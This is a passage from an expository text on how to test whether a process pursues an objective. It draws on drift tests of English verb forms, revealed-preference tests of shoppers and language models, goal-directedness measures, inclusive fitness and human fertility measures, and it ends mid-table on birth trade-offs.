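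If the authority instead draws two of the four lakes from a hat, there are six possible draws. The difference between the lakes with and without quotas would be 7.5, 50, −2.5, 22.5, −30 or 12.5 tonnes, depending on the draw. These average exactly 10 tonnes, the true average effect. Random choice gives this result without anyone having to know why some lakes have more fish than others.

A single draw can still be far from 10, so a real study would need many more lakes. With enough of them, lakes that do well by themselves will be about equally common in both groups, and the lakes without quotas will show roughly how the others would have done without them.

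The method measures an average effect, which can hide differences between lakes. The average effect in the table is 10 tonnes, but South would be worse off with a quota. An average effect of zero could mean that quotas do nothing, or that they help half the lakes and harm the other half equally. Comparing groups of similar lakes can reveal some of these differences, but nobody can observe the effect on one particular lake.

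The lakes must also not affect one another. If boats leave the lakes with quotas and fish in the others, the lakes without quotas will have fewer fish than if no quotas existed anywhere, and the comparison will exaggerate the benefit. The wild type in Fink and Manhart's study has the same weakness as a baseline, because it shares a flask with the mutant. If there is only one lake, or one ocean, the authority has nothing to randomise except perhaps the years in which the quota applies. Even then, fish that survive a year with a quota can still breed in the next year without one.

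### Pure drift as a baseline

When researchers cannot repeat a process or assign it at random, they can sometimes calculate what chance alone would have produced. Population geneticists do this with the Wright–Fisher model, in which each member of a new generation copies a randomly chosen member of the previous one. A type's share of the population then rises and falls by chance, even if the type has no advantage. These changes are called drift.

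*Detecting evolutionary forces in language change* (Newberry, Ahern and colleagues, 2017) applied the model to competing forms of English words, such as "sneaked" and "snuck". Speakers copy the forms they happen to hear, so one form can replace another by chance, through drift. Newberry and colleagues showed that when the data are averaged over long periods, drift can produce an S-shaped rise, which starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. Linguists often take such a curve as evidence that something favoured the new form.

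Drift is stronger in small populations. If each generation consists of 100 uses of a word and half of them initially take the regular form, that form's share will typically be about 24 percentage points away from one half after 25 generations. With 10,000 uses, the figure is about 2.5 points. Newberry and colleagues found larger random swings for rarer verbs among those whose changes looked most like drift. Rare words may therefore change faster than common ones even if nothing favours the new forms.

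To test for drift, they divided the history of each verb into periods and calculated the share v of its past-tense uses that took the regular form in each period. They then rescaled the change from one period to the next, using a method called the Frequency Increment Test:

Y = (new v − old v) / √(2 × old v × (1 − old v) × time between periods)

Drift produces larger changes over longer times and when both forms are common, and the denominator corrects for this. A rise from 5 to 15 per cent in ten years therefore counts more than twice as much as a rise from 50 to 60 per cent over the same period. Under drift, the values of Y should average zero, because drift favours neither form. An ordinary t-test shows whether the observed average is too far from zero to be plausible under drift.

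They applied this test to 36 verbs in a collection of American texts from 1810 to 2009. It rejected drift for six at the usual 5 per cent threshold. Four were moving towards the irregular form ("lit", "woke", "snuck" and "dove") and two towards the regular one ("weaved" and "smelled"). If all 36 verbs were drifting, about two would pass the threshold by chance. This fits the researchers' estimate that 30 per cent of the six are false alarms.

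Any of the other 30 results could still involve a real preference for one form, because the test can miss a preference if drift is strong enough to hide it. For example, Newberry and colleagues think speakers probably favour "knit" over "knitted", but too weakly to have had a visible effect.

They also studied how "You say not" became "You do not say". The test rejected drift for negative statements and commands but not for questions, where "do" had become common first. They suggest that "do" spread through questions by chance, and that speakers then favoured it elsewhere for consistency. This is possible, but failing to reject drift is weak evidence that drift caused the change in questions.

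### How grouping the years changes the result

Before running the test, researchers have to decide how to divide the years into periods. Newberry and colleagues used periods with roughly equal numbers of uses, so the periods were longer when the collection had fewer texts. For "lit" and "lighted", the first period covers 1810 to 1863 and the last covers 1994 to 2009.

*Challenges in detecting evolutionary forces in language change using diachronic corpora* (Karjus, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) repeated the analysis with 13 ways of grouping the same data. In most groupings, between three and seven verbs passed the threshold, so the broad conclusion that few verbs show clear selection still held. But which verbs passed depended on the grouping. "Sneak" passed in almost all the groupings with periods of varying length and in none with periods of fixed length. "Wed" did not pass in the original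 analysis but did with twice as many periods. Only four verbs, "light", "smell", "sneak" and "wake", passed in most groupings, and none passed in all.

Long periods can also hide a rapid change. In the original analysis, "burned" already made up 86 per cent of uses in the first period, so little change remained to explain. When the data are grouped by decade, its share rises from 36 to 62 to 82 per cent, which looks much more like selection than drift. But when Karjus and colleagues simulated pure drift, merging years into longer periods made false alarms more common.

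Two opposing forces can also look like drift if one follows the other. If speakers strongly favour one form for a century and then its rival, the rises and falls average out and the test detects neither preference. "Knitted" became more common relative to "knit" and later less common, so its history may be an example. As with the hatchery and the poachers, forces may have been acting even when the result is near zero.

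Guerrero Montero, Karjus and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable detection and quantification of selective forces in language change*, used a more accurate approximation of the Wright–Fisher model, which also works when one form is very rare. They identified ten verbs in the same collection as the most likely to be under selection. The ten include only three of the original six, but also "burn" and "spill", whose changes Newberry and colleagues had attributed to drift. The results still varied with the grouping, which the researchers think is partly because some histories are harder to classify than others.

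They also tried the method on Spanish words affected by spelling reforms in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Historians know when these reforms happened, and the method located them with good accuracy without being given the dates. This is evidence that it can detect a real outside force, although most influences on language are weaker and less sudden than an official reform.

Rejecting drift doesn't identify the cause, because the model combines everything that favours a form into one number. In English, the regular ending is easier to remember, but it sometimes produces an awkward repetition, as in "bleeded". A measured preference for "bled" shows only which pressure is stronger. To separate the two pressures, Guerrero Montero and colleagues compared verbs whose regular form repeats a consonant with those whose regular form doesn't. The second group shows what happens without the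 pressure to avoid repetition. They concluded that this pressure tends to outweigh the preference for regular forms.

Newberry and colleagues propose rhyme as another cause. "Dove" gained on "dived" in the twentieth century, when cars made "drove" much more common, and "quit" gained on "quitted" as "split" became more common. In all 11 cases where similar-sounding irregular verbs were becoming more common, the estimated preference was for the irregular form. But "wed" also gained on "wedded" while similar irregular verbs were declining, so rhyme can't be the whole explanation.

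## Telling whether a process pursues the objective at all

Newberry and colleagues showed that something other than drift favoured "snuck", but could not show what it was. The other measures have a similar limitation. Each calculates how well an outcome does on a given objective, but a process can do well on an objective that has nothing to do with why it behaves as it does. For example, the courier may take a fast route because it passes a bakery.

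### Objectives that fit anything

Any single trip is the best one for some objective, and the same is true of a longer record. Suppose the courier makes 30 trips, on days with different traffic, and can take any of eight routes each time. Whatever he does, he perfectly achieves the objective of driving those routes in that order. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that any measure of how far behaviour is directed at a goal needs some protection against objectives made to fit the behaviour.

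One way to avoid fitting the objective to the record is to name the objective before looking at the record. If a dispatcher predicts that the courier will take the fastest route every day, a driver who picks routes by rolling a die has one chance in eight of matching the prediction on any given day. Nobody could predict in advance from an objective that only restates the recorded routes.

The other protection is to count the bits needed to describe the objective. Recording which of eight routes the courier took needs 3 bits per trip, or 90 bits for all 30. The objective "drive exactly these routes in this order" also takes 90 bits to describe, so it saves nothing. Suppose instead that he took the day's fastest route on 27 of the 30 trips. A model in which he does so 90 per cent of the time, and otherwise picks one of the other seven at random, might take 20 bits to describe. Each trip on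 the fastest route then takes 0.15 bits to record and each exception 6.1 bits, for a total of 22.5 bits. Adding the description makes 42.5 bits, which is 47.5 fewer than the original 90.

This makes Yudkowsky's rule for attributing goals precise. It also limits how much could be due to luck: if the courier had chosen routes by rolling a die, the probability that any objective would save 47.5 bits is less than one in 100 trillion. But the length of a description depends on the language, so we have to choose the language before seeing the record. Otherwise someone could define a one-letter word to mean "exactly these routes in this order".

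### Choices that no single objective explains

Economists have a test that doesn't require naming the objective. It assumes only that a buyer ranks bundles of goods the same way throughout and always wants more. Suppose she has 10 to spend each week on coffee and tea.

| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | What she buys | Cost | Cost of the other week's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 coffee, 2 tea | 10 | 8 |
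| Week 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 coffee, 4 tea | 10 | 8 |

In week 1 she could have bought the second bundle for 8 and spent the other 2 on more coffee or tea. Since she didn't, she must prefer the first bundle to the second. By the same reasoning, her choice in week 2 means she prefers the second to the first. No fixed ranking on which more is better can explain both choices.

The assumption that more is better rules out the trivial objective of someone who values all bundles equally. Without this assumption, every buyer would pass, because any purchase in any week would be consistent with that objective.

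A conflict can also run through a chain, as when a buyer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference rules out all such conflicts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces it to a weaker axiom that Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of choices satisfies the generalized axiom exactly when some well-behaved utility function explains all of them.

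Because a single slip is enough to fail, Afriat also proposed an index of how serious the conflicts are. We pick a fraction e and count a bundle as rejected only if it cost at most e times what she spent. The index is the largest e at which no conflict remains. In the example, she spent 10 each time and the other bundle cost 8. The two choices conflict for any e above 0.8. At 0.8 the other bundle costs exactly as much as the reduced budget, so neither choice implies a strict preference and the conflict disappears. Her index is therefore 0.8, which economists interpret as wasting up to a fifth of her money through inconsistency.

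An index of 1 does not quite guarantee consistency, because the index can equal 1 despite a conflict if one of the comparisons is an exact tie in cost (*Revealed Rationality*, 2026). Suppose that in week 2 the buyer spends 11 on 3 coffee and 4 tea. In week 1 that bundle would have cost exactly 10, the same as the bundle she bought, and in week 2 her week 1 bundle would have cost only 8. Her choices conflict because each week she could have afforded the bundle she chose in the other. But with even a slightly smaller budget in week 1, she could not have afforded the week 2 bundle, so that comparison drops out and the index is 1.

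### How often a random buyer passes

A high index is weak evidence of optimisation if random choices would usually score as high. Suppose the buyer in the original example spends her 10 each week at a random point between all coffee and all tea. Her choices conflict only if she buys more than 3⅓ units of coffee in week 1, when it is expensive, and more than 3⅓ units of tea in week 2. Each has a one in three chance, so she fails one time in nine and passes eight times in nine. Passing therefore counts as only 0.17 bits of optimisation power. If she chose this way in 40 separate pairs of weeks, her chance of passing every test would be below 1 per cent.

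Some budgets cannot reveal a conflict between a buyer's choices. If prices stay the same and her income doubles in the second week, she could afford the first week's bundle in the second week but not the second week's bundle in the first, so she passes the test whatever she buys. In *The power of nonparametric tests of preference maximization* (1987), S. G. Bronars addressed this by simulating buyers who choose at random from the same budgets and measuring how often they fail the test. These simulated choices supply the test's default distribution.

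Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, tested 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person made 25 decisions about how to divide points between two accounts. The combinations they could choose from lay on a budget line, which changed with every decision. At the end, a computer picked one decision and one of the two accounts, each with equal probability, and the participant received €0.25 for every point in that account. According to the researchers, the budget lines crossed often enough to make the test powerful.

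The average index was 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12 per cent to remove a typical person's conflicts. People on low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points lower than those on high incomes, and older people 5.1 points lower than younger ones. In an earlier laboratory experiment, students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, even though they faced 50 budgets and so had more chances to contradict themselves.

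Among households of similar income, education and composition, a score one standard deviation higher on the index for the person who managed the money was associated with 15 to 19 per cent more wealth. The version published in 2014 reports the same range. Adding controls, such as income in earlier years, hardly changed this association. This suggests that the index captures something about decisions outside the experiment, though it doesn't prove that inconsistency made anyone poorer.

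Someone can make foolish choices and still have a perfect index. A participant who always puts every point in the first account is consistent, since she could be maximising the points in that account. But both accounts are equally likely to pay, so when a point costs twice as much in the first account, she is choosing a 50% chance of 50 points over a 50% chance of 100. Of the 1,182 participants, 29 behaved almost exactly like this.

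Choi and colleagues detected such choices by adding a mirror image of each decision, with the accounts and prices swapped. A person who cares only about her likely payment should be as willing to make the mirrored choice as the original. The woman who takes 50 points in the first account when it is more expensive would also take 50 in the second when that is more expensive. Each choice costs only half the budget at the other's prices, so the index falls from 1 to 0.5. Adding the mirror images lowered the average index across all participants from 0.881 to 0.733. The mirror images tested for a particular objective, which the researchers had to specify, whereas consistency alone showed only that a person's choices fitted some objective.

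A low score can also have several explanations. A person may misjudge a payoff or click on the wrong point, or her objective may change during the experiment. Choi and colleagues add that some people may handle a complicated task by following a simple rule. Their choices can then be perfectly consistent without reflecting what they want.

### Testing language models for consistency

Researchers have given language models similar tests. *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023) used 25 decisions in each of several domains. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) compared four models with 100 simulated agents that chose at random and found higher scores for the GPT and DeepSeek models than for Llama and Qwen. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) extended the index to moral questions by offering models different but overlapping sets of answers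 to the same survey.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* warns that results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the domain. It also questions applying the theory to prompts, because the theory assumes one agent choosing from explicit budgets, and a prompt is only an analogue of a budget. If a model answers as a cautious pensioner in one prompt and as a gambler in the next, its choices may conflict even though each character is consistent. *Revealed Rationality* therefore suggests fixing a role and testing consistency within it.

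### Estimating how strongly behaviour follows an objective

Given an objective, we can model behaviour that follows it imperfectly. A common model gives each option x a probability proportional to exp(β × u(x)), where u(x) is the option's utility and β (beta) is the strength of optimisation. At β = 0, all options are equally likely. As β grows, probability shifts towards the best options, and as β approaches infinity, the probability of choosing any other option approaches zero. If the courier wants to save time, the model gives the following predictions for the original eight routes.

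| Strength | Route A (30 min) | Route B (32 min) | Route C (40 min) | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 50.3 min |
| β = 0.07, so ten extra minutes halve a route's chance | 30% | 26% | 15% | 37.9 min |
| β = 0.14, so five extra minutes halve it | 45% | 34% | 11% | 33.7 min |
| β infinite | 100% | 0% | 0% | 30 min |

We estimate β as the value that makes the courier's recorded choices most probable. This is the value at which the model's average time equals his. A courier who averages 37.9 minutes therefore has an estimated β of 0.07. The estimate depends on the unit of utility, and would be 60 times as large if we measured the trips in hours.

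Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues applied this model to neurons in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems* (2021). The options are a neuron's possible settings, such as how steeply its response rises with stimulus strength. The utility is how well a neuron with those settings would do a proposed job, such as signalling whether the animal is facing a predator, prey or a mate. To test for optimisation, they calculate how much more probable the recordings are at the best-fitting β than at β = 0, then compare this ratio with those that neurons with random settings would produce.

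They tried this on three simulated neurons, using 20 stimuli and responses for each. The estimates of β were zero, moderate and infinite, but only the third neuron passed the usual 5 per cent threshold. With so few data, even a neuron whose settings did fairly well looked compatible with chance. With a great deal of data, an effect too small to matter biologically can pass the test, so they also estimated how strong the effect is by pooling many neurons.

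In one simulated population of 64 neurons, the true optimisation strength, β, was 12 and the estimate was 12.8. To make β interpretable, Młynarski and colleagues convert it into a normalised score, the share of the attainable gain over the average for randomly chosen settings. They also use the same fitted model to calculate how much of the range of possible settings remains, which is a kind of rarity measure. In this population, optimisation removed 1.75 bits of uncertainty, which left about 30 per cent of the range.

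In another simulated population, the neurons had very similar settings, clustered in a small region where utility was not high. The estimated β was zero. The similarity did not serve the proposed objective, so either another objective or some constraint had produced it. Młynarski and colleagues also applied the framework to three sets of real data, including recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. They warn that the results depend on the range of settings counted as possible, which is again the choice of outcome space.

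### How well the objective predicts behaviour

The estimate of β can't show whether a courier is trying to save time or just happens to be quick. Suppose he always takes route B because of the bakery. His average of 32 minutes gives a β of about 0.21, higher than any finite value in the table. But with that β, the model predicts that he takes route A more than half the time, and he never does.

MacDermott and colleagues measure this quality of prediction with maximum entropy goal-directedness, the average number of bits (or natural-logarithm units) by which the best-fitting model in this family predicts behaviour better than chance does. The model is as random as possible for the level of utility it achieves, so it adds no assumptions beyond the objective and the strength. A courier who always takes route B scores 1.5 bits, because the model gives his choice a probability of 36 per cent and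 chance gives it 12.5 per cent. A courier who always takes route A scores the full 3 bits, and one who chooses by rolling a die scores zero. The courier on route B has a normalised score of 0.90 for travel time, but saving time accounts for only half of the 3 bits needed to predict his choices with certainty.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that goes towards a piece of cheese 80 per cent of the time, when the cheese is equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse scores 0.28 bits, compared with 1 bit for a mouse that always goes towards the cheese. Changing the zero or the unit of the utility function doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to compensate. The score is always zero for an objective that the behaviour cannot affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 1 bit, since its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese's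 position. They suggest adding a minus sign in such cases.

They also tested the measure on a simulated agent in a windy grid, whose task was to reach a goal in one corner without falling off a cliff. Then they made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four along each edge. All the agents behaved optimally. The researchers also used a neural network to search for the objective that best predicts the behaviour, and the last column gives the score for that objective.

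| Length of the goal region | Score for the given objective | Score for the best-fitting objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

(The scores are in natural-logarithm units. The search can miss the best objective, which is why the last column can be lower than the middle one.)

Succeeding at an easier task is weaker evidence of pursuing it, because more kinds of behaviour would succeed. The score for the objective the agents optimised mostly fell as the goal region grew, but rose slightly for the largest region. The best-fitting objective scored about the same throughout, because the agents always headed for the nearest goal squares. An objective that rewarded only those squares therefore predicted their behaviour better than the one they had optimised.

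The last column shows how an objective found afterwards can displace the true one. MacDermott and colleagues rule out the extreme case, "do exactly this", by defining objectives over the results of actions rather than the actions themselves. They mention penalising complicated objectives as an alternative. The choice of which results to measure still matters. If we never thought of measuring whether the courier passes a bakery, he would look less goal-directed than he is.

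The type of mistake also affects the score. When an agent in the grid made a random move one time in ten, its score for the given objective was only 2.4. The score was probably so low because the model assigns serious mistakes a much lower probability than harmless ones, whereas this agent's random moves were as likely to go towards the cliff as in any other direction.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. One of their arguments is that the same behaviour can fit several goals, some more specific than others. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese or simply not to be hungry. They also argue that the calculation soon becomes impractical when two mice compete for one piece, because what each should do depends on what it expects the other to do, so the model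 needs assumptions about how they reason. They regard a goal-directedness score as a sign of how well a formal model fits a system, not as a property of the system.

MacDermott and colleagues would accept much of this because, like the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they hold that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. The first argument is also less damaging when we can change the conditions. Replacing the cheese with bread, for example, distinguishes a hungry mouse from one that wants cheese. If no possible change would distinguish two objectives, we can choose either without affecting our predictions.

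The measure can also fail to distinguish unwillingness from inability. A mouse that cannot smell cheese will wander at random even if it wants some. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a newer method by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who first estimate an agent's abilities from separate tasks, then compare its behaviour with the best that an agent with those abilities could achieve. This replaces the ideal optimum with something closer to a feasible one.

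### Populations that climb and organisms that maximise

People who say that natural selection maximises fitness may mean that it raises some quantity in the population, or that it produces organisms that behave as if they were maximising something. *Social evolution and the individual-as-maximising-agent analogy* (Paternotte, 2020) explains that neither claim implies the other. For example, organisms that each do the best they can for themselves may leave the population worse off.

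*Optimization of inclusive fitness* (Grafen, 2006) gives a formal argument for the claim about organisms. Inclusive fitness counts how an individual's actions change its own number of offspring and the number others have, with each effect on another individual multiplied by the relatedness between the two. For example, if an animal gives up one offspring so that its full sister (relatedness ½) can have three more, its inclusive fitness changes by −1 + ½ × 3 = +0.5.

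The argument starts from the Price equation, which describes how the average frequency p of a gene changes from one generation to the next:

w̄ Δp = Cov(w, p) + E(w Δp)

The first term on the right is the covariance between an individual's number of offspring, w, and its own frequency of the gene. It is positive if carriers have more offspring than non-carriers. The second term covers changes during inheritance, which average zero if each copy of a gene has a fair chance of being passed on.

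Grafen then writes each individual's number of offspring as a sum of the effects of everyone's actions. Adding up the effects each individual receives gives its ordinary fitness. He regroups the effects by the individual that causes them and shows that, with suitable values for relatedness, the gene's frequency changes according to its covariance with inclusive fitness.

Separately, he describes an imaginary decision-maker who chooses among the available behaviours to maximise expected inclusive fitness, using whatever information the organism has. He links the two descriptions by proving that selection always changes gene frequencies in the direction of higher inclusive fitness, and that if a population is at an equilibrium where no feasible mutation can spread, each individual behaves as the decision-maker would. Genetic complications can still stop inclusive fitness from rising, despite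 this effect of selection.

The proof needs several assumptions, each of which excludes some real behaviour.

| Assumption | An example it excludes |
|---|---|
| Effects on offspring add up | Two hunters together catch prey that neither could catch alone |
| Only the actor determines the effect | A gift of food is worth more to a recipient who can store it |
| Payoffs do not depend on how common a behaviour is | Entering another wasp's nest pays less as more wasps do it |
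| All individuals face the same set of problems | Some individuals are born into a harsher habitat than others |

Grafen acknowledges that effects often do not add up in nature. He defends the assumption that they do as a good approximation when effects are small. He also defends it as a necessary first step, because biologists have not settled how to define inclusive fitness when effects do not add up.

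Lehmann and Rousset (2014), in *Fitness, inclusive fitness, and optimization*, object that assuming additivity excludes much of social life. They show what happens without it in a model where each animal sacrifices itself with probability z. Suppose a survivor has 5 units of offspring if its neighbour sacrifices itself and 1 if not, and the relatedness of neighbours is ½. Selection then takes z to about 17 per cent, and the average animal has 1.39 units of offspring. The average would be highest, at 1.56, if z were 37.5 per cent.

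Animals in this model do behave as if they were maximising something, namely

log(1 − z) + ½ log(1 + 4z)

which peaks at 17 per cent. But this is neither the number of offspring nor inclusive fitness in Grafen's sense, and Lehmann and Rousset see no clear biological meaning in its parts. They obtain it by working out which way selection pushes z at every point and then constructing a function that rises in that direction. For a single trait that varies continuously, such a function nearly always exists, whatever selection does. It is therefore close to being a trivial objective, since it restates the path of evolution and predicts nothing more. They also argue that Grafen's definition of the optimum conflicts with established results about which behaviours are evolutionarily stable.

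Paternotte points out, as Grafen did in a 2014 reply, that the alternative functions also hold only under restrictive conditions. Paternotte concludes, pessimistically, that inclusive fitness either only approximates what individuals seem to maximise or gives only the direction of selection. Either way, nothing guarantees in general that organisms behave like maximisers.

Even if all of Grafen's assumptions hold, his result about individuals applies only to a population that no feasible mutant can invade. A species whose surroundings have changed recently, such as ours, may be far from that state. To find out whether its members behave as if maximising fitness, we have to compare what they do with what would leave the most descendants.

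## Birth rates as a test case

To judge whether people behave as if maximising fitness, we need to know how many descendants they have and how many they could have had. The first number is unusually easy to get because a birth is a single event with a date, a place and a known mother, so two clerks who count the births in a town should agree.

Churches and governments have kept such counts for centuries. Gillespie, Russell and Lummaa (2008), in *When fecundity does not equal fitness*, counted the children and grandchildren of Finnish women from the eighteenth- and nineteenth-century parish registers that clergymen had to keep by law. Modern Sweden has a register that links people to their parents. Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, give its estimated completeness as 99.6 per cent for mothers and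 97.7 per cent for fathers.

Birth rates can also be compared across many populations. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* covers 237 countries or areas. Many countries lack complete registers, so their figures are estimates and the report draws on censuses, 1,910 of them according to IISD's *Global population to peak this century*.

A reliable count does not settle what the objective is. Births, children who reach adulthood and grandchildren can all be counted, and a family can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

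### What one year's birth rate leaves out

The usual summary figure is the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and had children at a given year's birth rate for each age. Our World in Data's *Fertility rate* (2026) describes the calculation for whole continents. We add up the annual births per woman in the seven five-year age groups from 15–19 to 45–49, then multiply by 5 because a woman spends five years in each group. If the seven rates add up to 0.28, the total fertility rate is 1.4.

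The United Nations puts the world's fertility rate at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. Newser's *World population will peak in 2080* reports, from the same edition of the UN figures, that more than half of all countries are below 2.1 and almost a fifth are below 1.4. A rate of 2.1 is the usual figure for replacement, the level at which a population keeps its size in the long run without migration. IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* reports that Singapore's rate fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025.

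The total fertility rate can change even if family size does not. Suppose every woman has two children, but the average age at which women give birth rises from 28 to 29 over a decade. The mothers at the start of the decade were born 28 years earlier and those at the end 29 years earlier, so the decade's births come from women born over only nine years. The total fertility rate falls to 1.8 and returns to 2 once the average age stops rising.

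Delays of this kind explain much of the low fertility that rich countries recorded in recent decades. *New cohort fertility forecasts for the developed world* (Myrskylä, Goldstein and Cheng, 2013) estimated completed family sizes in 37 developed countries. In many countries with yearly rates of about 1.5, women were having about 1.8 children over their lives. *Cohort Fertility Measures Derived from Wpp 2024* (Gonnella, Kantorova and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to every country and found that swings in the yearly rate often had little effect on completed family size and never changed it suddenly.

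Completed family size is the better measure for our purpose, but we can calculate it without a forecast only for past generations (Bohk-Ewald, Li and Myrskylä, 2018, *Forecast accuracy hardly improves with method complexity when completing cohort fertility*). A claim about the completed family size of women who are now 30 therefore depends partly on births that have not happened yet.

Neither figure allows for child mortality. If women in one population have six births each and 40 per cent of the children die before adulthood, an average of 3.6 children per woman survive. If women in another have three births each and 1 per cent of the children die, the average is 2.97. The first population has twice as many births per woman but only about a fifth more surviving children.

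The replacement level also depends on mortality. It is above 2.1 where more girls die before they can have children, so a world fertility rate slightly above 2.1 can be too low to keep the population stable. *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time* reports on an August 2026 paper by Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who conclude that world fertility probably fell below replacement in 2026.

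An average also does not show how births are distributed. A rate of 2 could mean that every woman has two children, or that half have four and half have none. In the Swedish families that Goodman and her colleagues studied, people born between 1915 and 1929 had 1.7 children on average, but those with at least one child had an average of 2.3. About a quarter therefore had none, including those who died young.

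### Births as a share of an observed maximum

The demographer Ansley Coale devised an index that compares a population's births with the highest rates that demographers had reliably recorded. These came from married women among the Hutterites of the 1920s, a religious community in North America that rejected contraception. The index is

I = B / Σ (wᵢ × hᵢ)

Here B is the number of births in a year, wᵢ is the number of women in age group i, and hᵢ is the Hutterite birth rate at that age. The sum in the denominator is the number of births the same women would have had at the Hutterites' rates.

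The table gives these rates next to those of an imaginary country with a total fertility rate of 1.4.

| Age group | Births per 1,000 married Hutterite women | Births per 1,000 women in the imaginary country |
|---|---|---|
| 15–19 | 300 | 5 |
| 20–24 | 550 | 35 |
| 25–29 | 502 | 85 |
| 30–34 | 447 | 95 |
| 35–39 | 406 | 50 |
| 40–44 | 222 | 10 |
| 45–49 | 61 | 0 |
| Sum | 2,488 | 280 |
| Children per woman | 12.4 | 1.4 |

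If the country has 1,000 women in each age group, they have 280 births a year, compared with 2,488 at the Hutterites' rates, so the index is 280/2,488, or 0.11. The same shortcut gives about 0.18 for the world and 0.07 for Singapore.

Real age groups differ in size, which changes the result slightly. If the imaginary country had twice as many women aged 40 and over, its index would fall from 0.113 to 0.105, even if women of each age had children at the same rate as before.

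Coale also separated the effect of marriage from the effect of couples' behaviour within marriage. If hardly any births occur outside marriage, the index is the product of two others. The first is the share of births that would be to married women if all women had children at the Hutterites' rates. The second is married women's actual births as a share of the number they would have at those rates. Two populations can both have an index of about 0.35 for different reasons. In one, the two factors might be 0.50 and 0.70, because women marry late but then have many children. In the other, they might be 0.88 and 0.40, because nearly everyone marries young but couples stop after a few births.

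The Hutterite rates are an observed maximum rather than a biological limit. Hutterite mothers breastfed their babies, for example, which delays the next pregnancy. If demographers found a community that averaged 15 children and used its rates instead, the imaginary country's index would fall from 0.11 to 0.09 without any change in its birth rate.

In the terms used for the courier, this is a ratio to the best outcome if more births are always better. The index measures restraint in a broad sense, including late marriage, long breastfeeding and contraception, and it also falls when couples are infertile. It does not show that people in the imaginary country achieved only 11 per cent of what they were trying to do. Even populations in which couples do not deliberately limit their families score only about 0.5, because they average about six births per woman.

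Having as many births as possible does not leave the most descendants. In *When not to have another baby*, the anthropologist Ruth Mace (2014) describes an imaginary "Darwinian demon" that reproduces at the maximum rate. She explains that it would fail in the real world because births take a toll on the mother and siblings compete for what their parents can provide. To measure how far a birth rate falls short of maximising fitness, we need to know the number of births at which these drawbacks outweigh the gain from another child.

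### How many eggs a bird should lay

The ornithologist David Lack proposed that birds lay the number of eggs that will produce the most young the parents can feed. Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder (2016), in *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation*, explain that biologists before him thought birds laid enough eggs to make up for deaths and keep the species going. Lack replied that selection acts on individuals, so birds that reproduce more slowly than they could will lose out to others.

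Suppose each chick is less likely to survive in a larger clutch, because the parents have to divide the same food among more chicks.

| Eggs | Chance that each chick survives | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75% | 3.0 |
| 6 | 65% | 3.9 |
| 8 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 35% | 3.5 |
| 12 | 20% | 2.4 |

A clutch of eight eggs is best because it produces the most surviving young. It is two thirds the size of the largest clutch in the table, so an index like Coale's would wrongly show a shortfall of a third.

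Lack tested his idea by moving newly hatched chicks between nests, which made some broods larger and others smaller. If the birds had laid the best number, the unaltered broods should produce the most survivors. Biologists have since repeated the experiment with many species. In some studies the unaltered broods did best, but in others enlarged or even reduced broods did better.

Enlarged broods could do better by Lack's measure because it covered only one breeding attempt. In an experiment with kestrels, parents with extra chicks raised more of them but were less likely to survive to breed again, so they raised fewer over their lifetimes. In this case the researchers could defend the smaller clutch by measuring the harm to the parents that Lack had left out, without assuming a hidden one.

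### Birth spacing among the !Kung

Humans usually have one baby at a time, so the comparable decision for a mother is how long to wait before the next one. Nicholas Blurton Jones studied this in 1986 using data on the !Kung, who were hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari. *Why Do We Do What We Do?* (Mace, 2024) summarises his calculation. Short intervals between births raised infant mortality, while long ones reduced the number of births in a lifetime. An interval of about four years left the most surviving children, and this was also the median interval that the demographer Nancy Howell had recorded.

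A woman who gives birth every four years for 20 years has about five children, or 0.4 of the Hutterite total. If Blurton Jones was right, a !Kung mother could score 0.4 on the restraint index and 1 on the number of surviving children.

He suggested that the disadvantage of short intervals came from carrying. A mother who went out for food had to bring back what she gathered as well as any child too young to walk far, and two such children made a very heavy load. !Kung women who settled in cattle camps could leave their children behind, and their birth intervals became shorter, as we would expect if carrying were the problem. But settled women may also have had more food and fewer sexually transmitted infections, either of which could have shortened the intervals.

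Later studies cast doubt on the original result. According to Lawson and Borgerhoff Mulder, researchers found no trade-off between women's total births and their children's survival among hunter-gatherers, including the !Kung. In one of these studies, !Kung people with more siblings had more children of their own. Siblings can share food, help with childcare and give access to other places to forage, which may make up for each child getting less of the mother's attention.

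The prediction also matches only the median. Orzack and Sober's test requires individuals to fit the prediction too, but real birth intervals vary widely. Mace gives several possible reasons, including that women's optima differ because some have more help or better health than others.

Differences of this kind can hide a trade-off completely. Suppose that poor and rich families would have the following numbers of surviving children.

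| | With 4 births | With 8 births |
|---|---|---|
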